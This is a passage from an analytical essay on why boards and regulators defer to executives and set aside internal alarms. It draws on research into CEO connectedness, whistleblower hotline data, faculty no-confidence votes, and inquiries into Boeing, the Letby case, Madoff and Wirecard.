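Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, counted the directors and senior executives appointed during a chief executive's tenure at American companies. At companies with more of these appointees, fraud was more likely to occur and less likely to be detected. When it was detected, the chief executive was less likely to lose the job. Ties from shared schools, clubs or earlier employers had no significant effect. This suggests that owing one's position to the chief executive matters more than knowing them from elsewhere. Delaware's courts, however, look mainly at personal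 and business ties when they decide whether a director is compromised.

Nobody can observe undiscovered frauds, so the separate estimates for committing fraud and for detecting it rest on statistical assumptions. A chief executive who plans a fraud may also appoint loyal people in advance, in which case the appointments are a result of the plan. Either way, the danger for internal dissent is similar, because the senior executives who would normally pass an engineer's warning to the board may owe their jobs to the chief executive it concerns.

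### What better-informed boards do

Boards that know little can be too harsh as well as too lenient. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan studied 875 forced departures between 1993 and 2009 and found that boards dismissed chief executives more often when industry returns were low and, to a lesser extent, when market returns were low. Boards may be blaming them for bad luck, though a downturn can also expose weaknesses that good times had hidden.

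In *Monitoring Managers* (2013), Cornelli, Kominek and Ljungqvist studied 473 companies in formerly communist countries. The companies were backed by private equity funds, which take large stakes and usually sit on the board. The researchers had unusual access to the funds' files, which recorded what directors had expected, what had gone wrong and how competent they thought the chief executive was. This "soft" information explained dismissals much better than financial results did. Directors tended to dismiss chief executives who had gradually proved incompetent and to keep those whose companies had suffered from events beyond their control.

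Cornelli and colleagues tested whether dismissals improved performance by using legal reforms that gave boards more power in different countries at different times, and found that they did. The reforms may have coincided with other economic changes, and directors who record their reasons may be justifying a decision they have already made. Private equity directors also have far more money at stake than most directors. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach note that an earlier version of the study counted 94 per cent of departures as forced, and that private equity investors often buy a company intending to replace its leader.

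However, close involvement does not always lead to more dismissals. Cornelli and Karakaş (2013), in *CEO Turnover in LBOs*, examined companies that private equity funds had bought and taken off the stock market. After the buyouts, chief executives left less often, and their departures depended less on performance. The effect was stronger when the new owners were more closely involved, yet operating performance improved.

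Such a board would look captured on the measures that Coles and colleagues use, but its directors more likely know enough about the company to judge the chief executive on more than one bad year. The funds may also have chosen companies whose leaders they already trusted. A board's loyalty to an executive is therefore weak evidence of capture unless one knows what information the board had.

In *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) tested whether adding outside directors improves company performance. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, new American rules required some listed companies to appoint more outside directors, while others already complied. Because the changes at the first group were largely forced, there is much less concern that the results reflect companies choosing boards that suit them. Performance improved where outsiders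 could easily learn about the company, as judged by the number of stock analysts following it and the accuracy of their forecasts, and worsened where information was hard to get.

That agrees with Adams and Ferreira's argument that independence is of little use, and can do harm, when directors lack information. The main doubt about the study is that companies that had to change their boards may have differed in other ways from those that did not, and other parts of the same reforms may have affected the two groups differently. Analysts' forecasts are only a rough guide to what a director can find out. They measure how well outsiders can predict earnings, and a company with predictable earnings may still have a technical hazard that only its engineers understand.

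Boards can do something about this by planning for the chief executive's succession. According to *Changing of the Guards*, boards with such a plan learn faster about the leader's ability and base dismissals mainly on information about their own company. Better-run boards may simply be more likely to make these plans, but a board with a successor ready also has less to fear from bad news about the incumbent.

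### What directors lose by acting

Von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid (2025), in *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation*, found that directors who help to remove a bad chief executive lose support among shareholders. They used data on S&P 1500 companies from 2003 to 2017. Many directors sit on several boards, so when one board dismisses its chief executive, the researchers look at how shareholders vote on the same directors at their other companies, where the dismissal and the trouble behind it should have little direct effect.

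Von Meyerinck and colleagues report that the share of votes cast against directors or withheld from them rose by 1.20 percentage points at those elections, an increase of about a fifth on the average of 6.1 per cent. The increase is larger than the one after a company has to correct its accounts or faces a shareholders' class action, and about half as large as the one after a bankruptcy. It did not fade over the next three years. The directors were also more likely to leave the market for board seats, and those who found new seats tended to find them at smaller and less prestigious companies.

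The penalty in votes was almost the same when von Meyerinck and colleagues compared companies that dismissed their chief executive with others that had been equally likely to do so, given their performance and other characteristics, but did not. This suggests that shareholders were not just punishing the poor results that led to the dismissal. There was no penalty when a chief executive died suddenly, so distraction during the succession is an unlikely cause. A dismissal may still reveal bad news that the researchers could not measure. Even so, directors who expect to lose votes for dismissing a chief executive are probably right.

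Shareholders did not penalise directors for hiring a chief executive who later failed, which counts against the simplest version of reputational commitment. They penalised boards that had monitored poorly, acted only in reaction to events or had no successor ready. Intel's board acted reactively and had no successor ready in 2024, when it told Pat Gelsinger to retire or be removed and replaced him with two interim chiefs. Directors who have overseen a leader for years therefore have a reputation to protect even if they did not hire that person.

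Unforced departures brought no penalty. This gives directors a reason to arrange the kind of polite exit seen in the Israeli minutes, and to hesitate when an insider raises an alarm. Suddenly dismissing the chief executive in response is likely to look reactive and make people ask why the board had not known sooner.

*Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) uses records of independent directors' votes from 2004 to 2012, which Chinese stock exchanges require companies to disclose. It compares directors on the same board who voted on the same proposal, so differences between companies or proposals cannot explain the results. Directors with more of their career ahead of them, or more reputation to protect, were more likely to dissent. Dissenters later gained more outside directorships, and regulators were less likely to punish them.

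The directors were not a random sample, and those who dissented may have been more capable people who would have done well anyway. The rewards for dissent may also depend on publicity. A published vote shows investors and regulators which director objected. An American director who argues against the chief executive in a closed meeting and then votes with the majority gets no public credit. If the board later dismisses the chief executive, shareholders cannot tell that director from colleagues who resisted the dismissal, and may withhold their votes from all of them.

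## Data on employee reports, petitions and no-confidence votes

Figures on dismissals do not record whether anyone inside the company had complained about the chief executive. Data on complaints come from firms that run employee hotlines and from government agencies that protect or reward whistleblowers. The best data on collective dissent come from American universities, where faculties hold formal votes on their presidents.

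### From the employee to the investigator

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required American public companies to let employees report accounting concerns anonymously. Most do this through a hotline, which may take reports by phone, web page or email.

Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, tested these hotlines by sending nearly 250 companies four inquiries, which asked for guidance on manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. In a 2018 draft of the study, *The Difficulty of Being Good*, he reported that 20 per cent of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced messages. But more than 90 per cent replied in good time, and he concluded that people who say companies routinely disregard allegations are overstating the problem.

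Companies that Soltes predicted to have weak internal controls, and so the most likely to have something to report, were more likely to discourage anonymous reports. They also tended to answer the bribery inquiry by approving the conduct without asking for details.

A company can also reply to reports promptly without investigating them. According to an audit manager quoted by Soltes, the hotline at ADT, a security-systems company, received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year, but nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. One theft prompted more than seven calls over two years and cost the company more than $100,000. The loss might have been $7,000 if someone had looked into the first call.

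Most companies in the study paid an outside firm to take the reports, but one of their own departments, such as legal, internal audit or human resources, then handled them. Directors therefore depend on managers for much of what they learn from a hotline, as they do for board papers.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 American public companies, using data from NAVEX, the largest hotline provider. Human-resources matters such as harassment, discrimination and breaches of workplace policy made up 54.9 per cent of the reports, so a director who expects the next report to be about a dispute between colleagues will usually be right. Another 15.7 per cent concerned business integrity (including bribery and falsified records), 11.8 per cent the misuse of company assets, and 8.1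 per cent workplace safety. Accounting, the subject for which Congress required the hotlines, made up 0.7 per cent.

In NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026*, which covers 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organisations, the median time to close a case rose from 21 days in 2024 to 28 in 2025. If an engineer reports a danger a week before a product launch, an investigation of median length will end after the launch unless the board delays it.

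### How many reports hold up

A substantiated report is one whose allegation an investigation found to be at least partly true. At the median organisation in the 2025 data, investigators substantiated 44 per cent of reports, slightly fewer than the 46 per cent of the year before. The rate varies a good deal by subject:

| Subject of the report | Share substantiated, 2025 | Median days to close |
|---|---|---|
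| Misuse of company assets | 74% | 30 |
| Product quality and safety | 69% | 36 |
| Health and safety | 64% | 23 |
| Workplace civility | 48% | 31 |
| Accounting and auditing | 46% | 40 |
| Harassment | 45% | 30 |
| Bribery and corruption | 40% | 68 |
| Discrimination | 32% | 32 |
| Retaliation | 16% | 35 |

These figures come from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and has an interest in showing that they work. Its customers, rather than NAVEX, decide which reports are true. Morrison (2026) notes in *Benchmarking* that the data include only customers with ten or more reports in the year. That leaves out organisations whose employees report almost nothing, possibly because they are afraid.

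The rate also excludes reports that lacked enough information to reach a conclusion. If 20 of every 100 reports lacked it, investigators would confirm 44 per cent of the other 80, or about 35 of the original 100.

More than half of the reports that companies investigate to a conclusion turn out to be wrong, and many of the rest concern matters too small for a board. This is the best evidence that overseers are right to defer to executives.

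But the evidence supports checking reports before acting on them, not ignoring them. In the earlier example of a product launch, a 6 per cent chance of danger was enough to justify a review, and even the least successful kind of report in the table is confirmed more often than that. Reports about product safety, which most resemble an engineer's warning, prove at least partly true more than two-thirds of the time. Many of them probably concern faults that someone has already seen, though, and a forecast that a new product will be dangerous is harder to confirm.

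Some unsubstantiated reports may also be true. The investigators usually work for management, which may make them reluctant to confirm an allegation against a senior executive. Substantiation rates range from 8 to 83 per cent across the middle 80 per cent of organisations. Employees seem unlikely to differ that much in honesty or judgement, so some organisations must investigate more thoroughly than others or apply a lower standard of proof.

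Investigators substantiate about half of named reports but only about a third of anonymous ones, so the auditors in Guthrie and colleagues' experiment who gave less credence to anonymous allegations had some justification. Part of the gap may arise during the investigation, because investigators can question a named employee, whereas only 31 per cent of anonymous reporters at the median organisation returned to the reporting system after filing.

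Allegations of retaliation are the hardest to interpret. Employees facing dismissal for poor work have a reason to claim they are being punished for speaking up. But a manager who wants to punish a critic can cite another reason, leaving an investigator with little evidence. A rate of 16 per cent is consistent with both false claims and retaliation that investigators could not prove.

### Whether many reports are a bad sign

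A board that sees a rise in reports could conclude that misconduct is spreading or that employees have come to trust the hotline. Stubben and Welch found that companies with more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, a 2018 version of the study found that a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the reporting system was associated with 3.8 per cent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 9.1 per cent less in total settlements.

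Internal reports could cause this by letting managers fix a problem before it reaches a court. But even if the hotline has little effect, companies whose managers behave well may both attract more reports, because employees expect a fair hearing, and break fewer laws. More active systems also tended to belong to older, more profitable companies. Stubben and Welch controlled for measurable differences like these, but they could not measure how honest a company's managers were.

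Either way, the result is evidence against assuming that a company with many complaints has many troublemakers. According to Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing Can Signal That Your Firm Is Doing Something Right*, Welch has argued that boards should demand data on internal reports. A count would at least show directors how many reports they are not hearing about.

### Who exposes fraud, and at what price

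Hotline data cover only people who reported internally. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied every publicly reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one.

A manuscript of *Who Blows the Whistle* attributes 34 per cent of fraud detections to the companies' own governance. Nearly all of these came with a change of management or a financial crisis, so boards and managers seldom exposed a fraud while the company was doing well under the same leaders. The figures exclude frauds that boards stopped early enough to keep private.

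Employees were the most frequent source in the other 152 cases and accounted for 17 per cent of them. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, accounted for 14.5 per cent, journalists and industry regulators for 13 per cent each, and auditors for 10.5 per cent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), America's stock-market regulator, accounted for about 7 per cent.

Employees had the best access to information, but many suffered for using it. In 37 per cent of the 27 employee cases, the whistleblower hid his or her identity. Of the 17 whose names became known, 14 (82 per cent) lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties substantially changed. Many also said that they had to move to another industry or town.

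The sample is tiny, and some of the 17 may have spoken because they had already lost their jobs. There was a wrongful dismissal suit in 29 per cent of the named cases, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the dismissal followed an internal complaint or provoked an external one. On the other hand, these people chose to speak, so they presumably expected to lose less than those who kept quiet.

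Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with 14 to 15 per cent of auditors whose clients' frauds came to light in some other way.

Employees expose a larger share of frauds in industries where they can be rewarded for it. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the American government can collect 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. These rewards are often available in health care because the government pays for much of it. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in that industry, against 14 per cent in industries where such rewards are not available. The share of frivolous lawsuits was also lower in health care than elsewhere, which suggests that the rewards did not encourage baseless claims.

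### Complaints to government agencies

American employees who believe their employer punished them for reporting misconduct can often complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, but they rarely get a ruling in their favour. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined the decisions from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, whose protection for whistleblowers many scholars had praised. Employees won 3.6 per cent of cases at the first stage and 6.5 per cent of appeals. According to The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, 361 cases had reached a first decision, so about 13 employees had won at that stage.

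The most recent figures in OSHA's published tables, for the year to September 2023, are similar. Of 114 outcomes under Sarbanes-Oxley, 2 were rulings for the employee, 73 were dismissals and 17 were settlements. In the rest, the employee withdrew the complaint or took it to court. Across all the laws that OSHA enforces, it ruled for the employee in 23 of 3,649 cases, or 0.6 per cent, and dismissed 2,154, or 59 per cent. Employees reached a settlement in another 868, or 24 per cent, so counting only rulings understates their chance of getting something from a complaint. A settlement does not show whether the employer had done wrong or just found it cheaper to settle.

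Retaliation cases decide whether an employer broke the law by punishing a whistleblower, so the employee can lose even if the original warning was true. Moberly told a congressional subcommittee that judges had found a legal defect in more than 95 per cent of the Sarbanes-Oxley cases before them, according to Fulcrum Inquiry (2008). An employee could lose by missing the 90-day deadline, reporting the wrong type of misconduct or working for the wrong type of company. A board might still mistake the dismissals for proof that most whistleblowers are wrong.

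Federal employees have a separate agency, the Office of Special Counsel. Its *OSC Delivers Exceptional Performance in Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) reports nearly 400 favourable outcomes that year, including changes to agencies' policies, in cases about prohibited personnel practices. These practices include retaliation but also other abuses, such as nepotism. We can't compare this figure with OSHA's record without knowing how many cases employees lost.

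The SEC pays whistleblowers for information rather than compensating them for retaliation. They can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties when their information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records about 27,000 tips, awards of more than $60 million to 48 people, and the denial of awards to 275, so about one in seven of the claimants it decided on succeeded. The law firm Outten & Golden (2026) puts the previous year's awards at $255 million. By August 2026, total payments for fiscal year 2026 were running slightly higher than in 2025, but Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, reports that the average award had never been smaller.

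Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips. Anyone who read a random sample would conclude that most tips were useless, although the remaining 15,000 could include many good ones. Some sorting by source is therefore unavoidable. The 48 awards do not measure how many tips were true, because an accurate tip may not lead to a large penalty, and one that does usually takes years.

### Staff petitions against a chief executive

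Petitions are harder to count than hotline reports because no agency or company registers them. Collective Action in Tech, a volunteer project, keeps a public archive of protests by technology workers. The archive is useful for finding cases but cannot be used to calculate a success rate, which is true of any list of public disputes.

The best-known employee petition against the chief executive of a technology company outside AI was at Activision Blizzard, the maker of *Call of Duty*. In November 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Bobby Kotick, who had led the company for thirty years, had known about allegations of sexual misconduct and had not told the board about all of them. The board said the same day that it remained confident he had properly handled the problems brought to his attention. More than 1,000 employees and contractors then signed a petition for his removal. Kotick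 was still chief executive when Microsoft agreed to buy the company in January 2022, and he left at the end of 2023, after the sale closed.

All three explanations for excessive deference could apply here. Kotick had a long and profitable record, which in Hermalin and Weisbach's model gives a chief executive influence over the board. The report alleged that he had kept information from the directors. The directors had also already backed him in public, so granting the petition would have meant reversing themselves within days.

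In their defence, the directors could also cite the company's settlement with California's civil rights agency, which ended the agency's lawsuit in December 2023 for about $54 million. The settlement stated that no court or independent investigation had substantiated claims of widespread harassment at the company. That wording was part of a negotiated agreement, so it is weaker than a finding that the claims were false. But even if Kotick was innocent, the board's speed is difficult to defend, because it could not have investigated a long newspaper report in a few hours.

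Petitions against a decision may succeed more easily than petitions against a person, because nobody has to admit to having appointed the wrong leader. In 2018, Google chose not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after several thousand employees signed a letter opposing it.

### Votes of no confidence in university presidents

American faculties hold no-confidence votes on their presidents often enough for researchers to count the results, but petitions at AI companies are not yet common enough for that. The votes have no legal force, because only the governing board can remove a president. They are also unusual. *What's Behind the Surge in No-Confidence Votes?*, from the American Association of University Professors, reports a 2021 survey in which 7.4 per cent of 396 respondents said that their institution had held one against an administrator in the previous three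 years.

Boards often back the president immediately. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *The Past Month Has Seen a Flurry of No-Confidence Votes* described votes by all or part of the faculty at eight institutions in spring 2024, many of them about police action against student protests. At three, the board or its chair declared support. The chair at Kentucky said the board "unequivocally supports" the president. At Indiana, where 93.1 per cent of voters had no confidence in the president, the chair said she would serve "for years to come". At a fourth institution, in Wisconsin, senior administrators of the state university system gave the chancellor their "full support". The article mentions no board or system administrator who sided with the faculty.

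Some boards go further and act against the body that voted. The University of Kentucky's trustees were already replacing the university senate with an advisory body when the senate passed its resolution. AAUP's *College and University Governance* (2011) recounts that Idaho's state board of education suspended the faculty senate at Idaho State University in 2011, one week after the faculty voted no confidence in the president. The board acted on the president's recommendation.

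The Chronicle found in 2022 that 51 per cent of presidents left within a year of a no-confidence vote. Its sample was 235 votes between 1989 and 2022, according to *Votes of No Confidence, Failed or Otherwise, Damage Both the Faculty* (2025), a post on LetsGoDU, a University of Denver blog. Nadler, Lu and Miller (2017), in *Power of the Faculty*, searched two years of higher-education news and found 57 votes. The president left within six months in 32 cases (56 per cent), and 21 of those departures were involuntary. The others included retirements, jobs elsewhere and two promotions within the same university system.

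For comparison, Miami University's *Who will lead your university in the future?* cites a 2017 average presidential tenure of 6.5 years, which implies that about 15 per cent of presidents leave in an ordinary year. Presidents therefore leave about three times as often after a vote of no confidence.

The vote itself may cause only part of the difference. Faculties hold these votes when a university is already in trouble, and a budget crisis or a scandal could have ended the presidency anyway. The Chronicle judged that votes had contributed to 13 per cent of presidents' resignations between 2018 and 2023. Both samples also rely on publicly recorded votes, and the more dramatic disputes are probably easier to find. Sean McKinniss, who keeps a database of the votes, told The Ithacan, a student newspaper, that most presidents stay on at first and usually leave within a few years, but that the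 vote's role in their departure is often unclear.

Mae Kuykendall, a law professor who studies these disputes, says in The Chart's *Expert* that the board's instinctive reaction is "to support authority", and that the president often leaves quietly within a year under a settlement. WPR's *No Confidence Votes Unlikely to Impact UW System Leadership* reports that she calls this a "soft firing", in which the board dismisses the faculty's concerns for a year or more and then pays the president a large sum to leave.

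A board's public backing of an executive is therefore a poor predictor of what it will do. Directors and trustees have reasons to delay even when they agree with a complaint. A board that removed a president the day after a vote would encourage further votes and would have no successor ready. Von Meyerinck and colleagues found that shareholders penalise company directors for forced dismissals but not for unforced departures, and trustees may expect similar treatment from donors and politicians. A university can usually survive another year under a weak president, but delay does much more harm when the complaint is about a hazard, such as a dangerous product that may injure people while it stays on the market.

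A board may initially support a president because it has been captured, or because it is defending its own policy. Nietzel and Ambrose (2026), both former university presidents, point out in *No-confidence votes in higher education are not just theatre* that faculties sometimes condemn a president for carrying out what the board asked for. They examined about 75 votes for a book on the subject. They consider some fully justified and others impulsive, including some over how presidents handled the Covid pandemic, when they had to decide quickly.

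Faculties sometimes reject no-confidence motions against their leaders, which makes the votes more informative than they would be if every motion passed. Higher Ed Dive reported that Michigan State University's faculty overwhelmingly passed a motion of no confidence in the trustees in 2026 but rejected one against the president by 740 votes to 522.

A president's departure after a no-confidence vote does not show that the faculty was right. Banner (2025), in *Voting 'No Confidence' in the University President*, studied ten years of data on American public universities and found that women were significantly more likely than men to leave after a vote. Unless the complaints against women were better founded, something other than their merits affected who stayed.

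A disputed decision may also stand after the leader leaves. In 2025, faculty at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln fought programme cuts that Chancellor Rodney Bennett had proposed to close a budget deficit. They spoke at board meetings, offered alternatives and passed the university's first vote of no confidence. Higher Ed Dive reports that Bennett resigned less than two months after the vote, shortly after the board approved his cuts.

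## Inquiries into alarms that boards and regulators set aside

Courts, legislatures and public inquiries can often find out what an overseer knew at the time, because they can demand emails and minutes and question witnesses. Complaint figures and faculty votes usually show only what the overseer did.

### Warnings that stopped before they reached the overseer

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS reacted to a false sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for breach of their duty of oversight, and Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let most of the suit proceed (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, 2021). She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume the shareholders' allegations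 were true.

According to those allegations, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, no regular discussion of it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers reported when they chose to, and their reports were mostly favourable. Employees had complained to managers about the safety of the 737 MAX, but the complaints went no further. The law firm Weil (2021) points out that where the company's papers recorded no discussion of safety, Zurn inferred that there had been none. That is a fair way to decide whether a case deserves a trial, but directors may have discussed safety without anyone recording it in the minutes.

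In November 2018, after the first crash, the directors could read in the newspapers that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured the board that the aircraft was safe. The board held its first call about the crash more than three weeks after it happened, and made attendance optional. It then put off any investigation of its own until the regulators had finished theirs. Zurn thought it reasonable to infer that the directors had treated the crash as a public-relations problem and had passively accepted what management told them.

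Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737, urged his superiors in June 2018 to halt production because overworked staff were making mistakes. He wrote to Muilenburg that December and directly to the board in February 2019, less than three weeks before the second crash. His warnings concerned workmanship, whereas investigators mainly blamed the design of MCAS, and Boeing denied that his concerns had anything to do with the crashes. An inquiry limited to his letter could have missed the fatal fault, but the letter and the first crash together justified a wider review of the aircraft, which would probably have reached MCAS because Boeing's engineers were already rewriting it.

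Before the first crash, the main cause was the board's dependence on information from executives, which it had done little to reduce. Dependence explains less of what happened afterwards, when the directors had reason to ask questions and chose to wait. In November 2019 the chairman, David Calhoun, said on television that Muilenburg had done everything right, but the board removed Muilenburg the following month. Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* notes that Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers. That left only the directors facing trial in this suit, for failing to ask questions, although managers had failed to inform them. The suit was settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, so no trial tested the allegations.

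The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had far more expertise than the board but also depended on Boeing, because it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. The Democratic majority on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published an investigation of this arrangement in September 2020. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response within four seconds. The committee found that four Boeing employees with FAA duties knew about the test, but neither they nor Boeing told the FAA. When Boeing surveyed employees with such duties in 2016, 39 per cent of those who replied said they faced undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen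 if they reported it.

The committee also described conduct closer to regulatory capture. FAA managers sided with Boeing and overruled agency specialists who wanted the 737 MAX's rudder cables better protected against debris from a shattered engine. The FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, had worked for the industry's trade association between two periods at the agency. The committee did not show that anyone at the FAA favoured Boeing in return for a job. The rudder cables played no part in the crashes, so the managers may have judged that risk correctly. A separate expert panel appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures and that delegating work to manufacturers was sound. The committee and the panel can both be right if those procedures left the FAA uninformed.

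After the first crash, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying even though its own analysts estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix to MCAS, there would be about fifteen more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency relied on a notice reminding pilots how to respond while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came about three months after the estimate. Managers could believe that a delay of some months carried a small risk, because fifteen crashes over several decades is roughly one every two or three years for a full fleet, and fewer for the few hundred aircraft then in service.

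### A warning that arrived with the executives' interpretation

Senior doctors at the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England took their concerns about a nurse, Lucy Letby, to the board in person. They had noticed that she was on duty when babies on the neonatal unit unexpectedly collapsed or died. Juries later convicted her of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others between June 2015 and June 2016.

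The convictions are disputed. Letby maintains her innocence, and judges twice refused her permission to appeal in 2024, as Hits Radio's *Lucy Letby* reports. In February 2025, an international panel of medical experts approached by her lawyers said it had found no medical evidence of murder. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send cases back to the Court of Appeal, was still considering hers in September 2026.

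Two of the unit's paediatricians attended an extraordinary board meeting on 14 July 2016. The BBC (2024), covering the former chairman's evidence about it, described the doctors' suspicions of Letby as the "elephant in the room". Ham (2026), in *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report*, writes that the board accepted the actions its senior executives had taken or proposed and did not call the police. The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health reviewed the unit that September. One non-executive director, a former head of a local council, thought Letby would be a risk to patients even under supervision. He raised this with the nursing director and kept the chairman informed, but the other directors appear to have backed the chairman, who thought the executives had done enough. That view did not change until May 2017.

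Meanwhile, the executives handled the alarm partly as a dispute between colleagues. By early 2017 Letby had won a grievance and was exploring a return to clinical work, according to Patient Safety Learning. The chief executive, Tony Chambers, asked the doctors to attend mediation with her. An employer owes an accused nurse a fair hearing, but a grievance procedure is meant to settle how colleagues have treated one another and cannot establish why babies died.

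Lady Justice Thirlwall's public inquiry published its report on 15 September 2026. Pilling, Barlow and Payne (2026) report in *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds* that she found "a complete failure" to protect babies on the unit, and wrote that action is required when a member of staff is suspected of deliberate harm, even if colleagues are not sure of guilt. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026) adds that she criticised outside bodies. She said that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, had not considered the data or asked the right questions, and that the Royal College should have known at once that this was a matter for the police. She also described "an exercise in spin" to avoid calling the police.

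The dispute over the convictions affects some of these findings more than others. Senior managers asked Thirlwall to pause her inquiry while Letby's lawyers sought a review of the case. She refused, saying she would report a total failure of safeguarding whatever the outcome, according to Patient Safety Learning. Her reasoning resembles the threshold rule for acting on an alarm. Moving a nurse away from patients while the police investigate does far less harm than a baby's death, so a modest probability of danger justifies it. An early police investigation might also have cleared an innocent nurse sooner. But Thirlwall's conclusion that earlier action would have saved some babies depends on Letby's guilt. If the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions, the executives might have been right to doubt the accusation, but they would still have been wrong to keep the police out.

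The timing also limits what the board can be blamed for. Letby committed all the crimes of which she stands convicted before the July meeting, so a bolder board could not have prevented them then, although it could have brought in the police ten months earlier. Any missed chance to save those babies came while the doctors' concerns were still with managers.

The former chairman, Sir Duncan Nichol, believes that executives misled the board. Morning Star's *Hospital bosses were misled, former chairman claims* reports that they had told it there was "no criminal activity pointing to any one individual". Chambers told the inquiry that he had acted in good faith, according to The Independent. Nichol has an interest in blaming the executives, and the board could have questioned the two paediatricians at its meeting. Still, the board's dependence on executives seems to be the main cause, followed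 by a lack of skill. Ham, who has served on several health-service boards, says that non-executive directors typically work three or four days a month and that few have clinical training. He finds it strange that Thirlwall spared the board, because the health service's code gives it final responsibility for failures in care. Police are investigating possible corporate manslaughter at the hospital, and may reveal more about what the directors knew.

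### A warning the regulator did not know how to check

Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying investors supposed profits out of other investors' money. He confessed in December 2008. The SEC's Inspector General, David Kotz, reported in August 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992. It carried out three examinations and two investigations, and missed the fraud each time.

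The best-known complaints came from Harry Markopolos, who had tried to reproduce Madoff's returns for a rival investment firm and concluded that they were impossible. His 2005 memorandum listed about thirty warning signs. For example, Madoff would have needed more stock-index options than existed on the exchange to protect as much money as he claimed to manage. Markopolos had never worked for Madoff, so this was not internal dissent, but the SEC was in a similar position to a board that receives a technical warning from an engineer.

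SEC staff mostly questioned Madoff himself. When his answers conflicted, they asked him again or accepted his explanation. In one examination, they drafted a letter asking an outside body for records of his trades but never sent it, because going through the records would have taken too long. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators the number of his account at the clearing house that holds American shares. He later told Kotz that he had expected one call to the clearing house to expose him within days, but nobody made the check that would have shown the shares were not there.

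Kotz blamed most of this on inexperience and poor planning. Examiners kept looking for improper trading, which they knew how to look for, when the question was whether Madoff traded at all. Some also discounted Markopolos because he was neither an employee nor an investor and seemed to want a reward. But they could have settled his claim by checking the clearing house's records, whatever his motives.

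Kotz looked for evidence of capture and found none. An official who had supervised one of the examinations later married Madoff's niece, but Kotz found no evidence that the relationship had affected the work, or that senior officials had interfered. The press had already reported the marriage, so he had reason to be thorough. But his own impartiality later came into question. In 2012 an outside review found that he and Markopolos were friends, and could not establish when the friendship had begun. His harsh view of the SEC's staff therefore calls for some caution, though the unsent letter and the unmade call are documented.

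So the main cause was lack of skill, which made the SEC dependent on the firm's data. Staff who did not know that they could settle the question through a clearing house had to rely on Madoff for the answer.

### Overseers who had already taken a side

In January 2019 the Financial Times reported that staff in the Singapore office of Wirecard, a German payments company, appeared to have forged contracts. The report was based on documents supplied by a lawyer in that office. Wirecard replied that the newspaper was working with short sellers. The company collapsed in June 2020, after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist.

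The first actions of Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, were against Wirecard's critics. In February 2019 it banned new short positions in the company's shares for two months, which many investors took as a sign that it believed Wirecard. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists and several short sellers. Meanwhile, BaFin asked a private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, to examine part of Wirecard's accounts, and waited more than a year for an answer. German law had the panel examine accounts before BaFin did, but the panel had few staff and no powers to search for evidence. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020.

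The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, reviewed the case and reported in November 2020. It found that BaFin did not know enough about its employees' shareholdings, and that frequent and detailed reporting to the finance ministry created a risk of political influence. It also found that the panel's examination had not properly addressed the allegations in the press. ESMA did not conclude that Wirecard had bribed or befriended anyone at BaFin.

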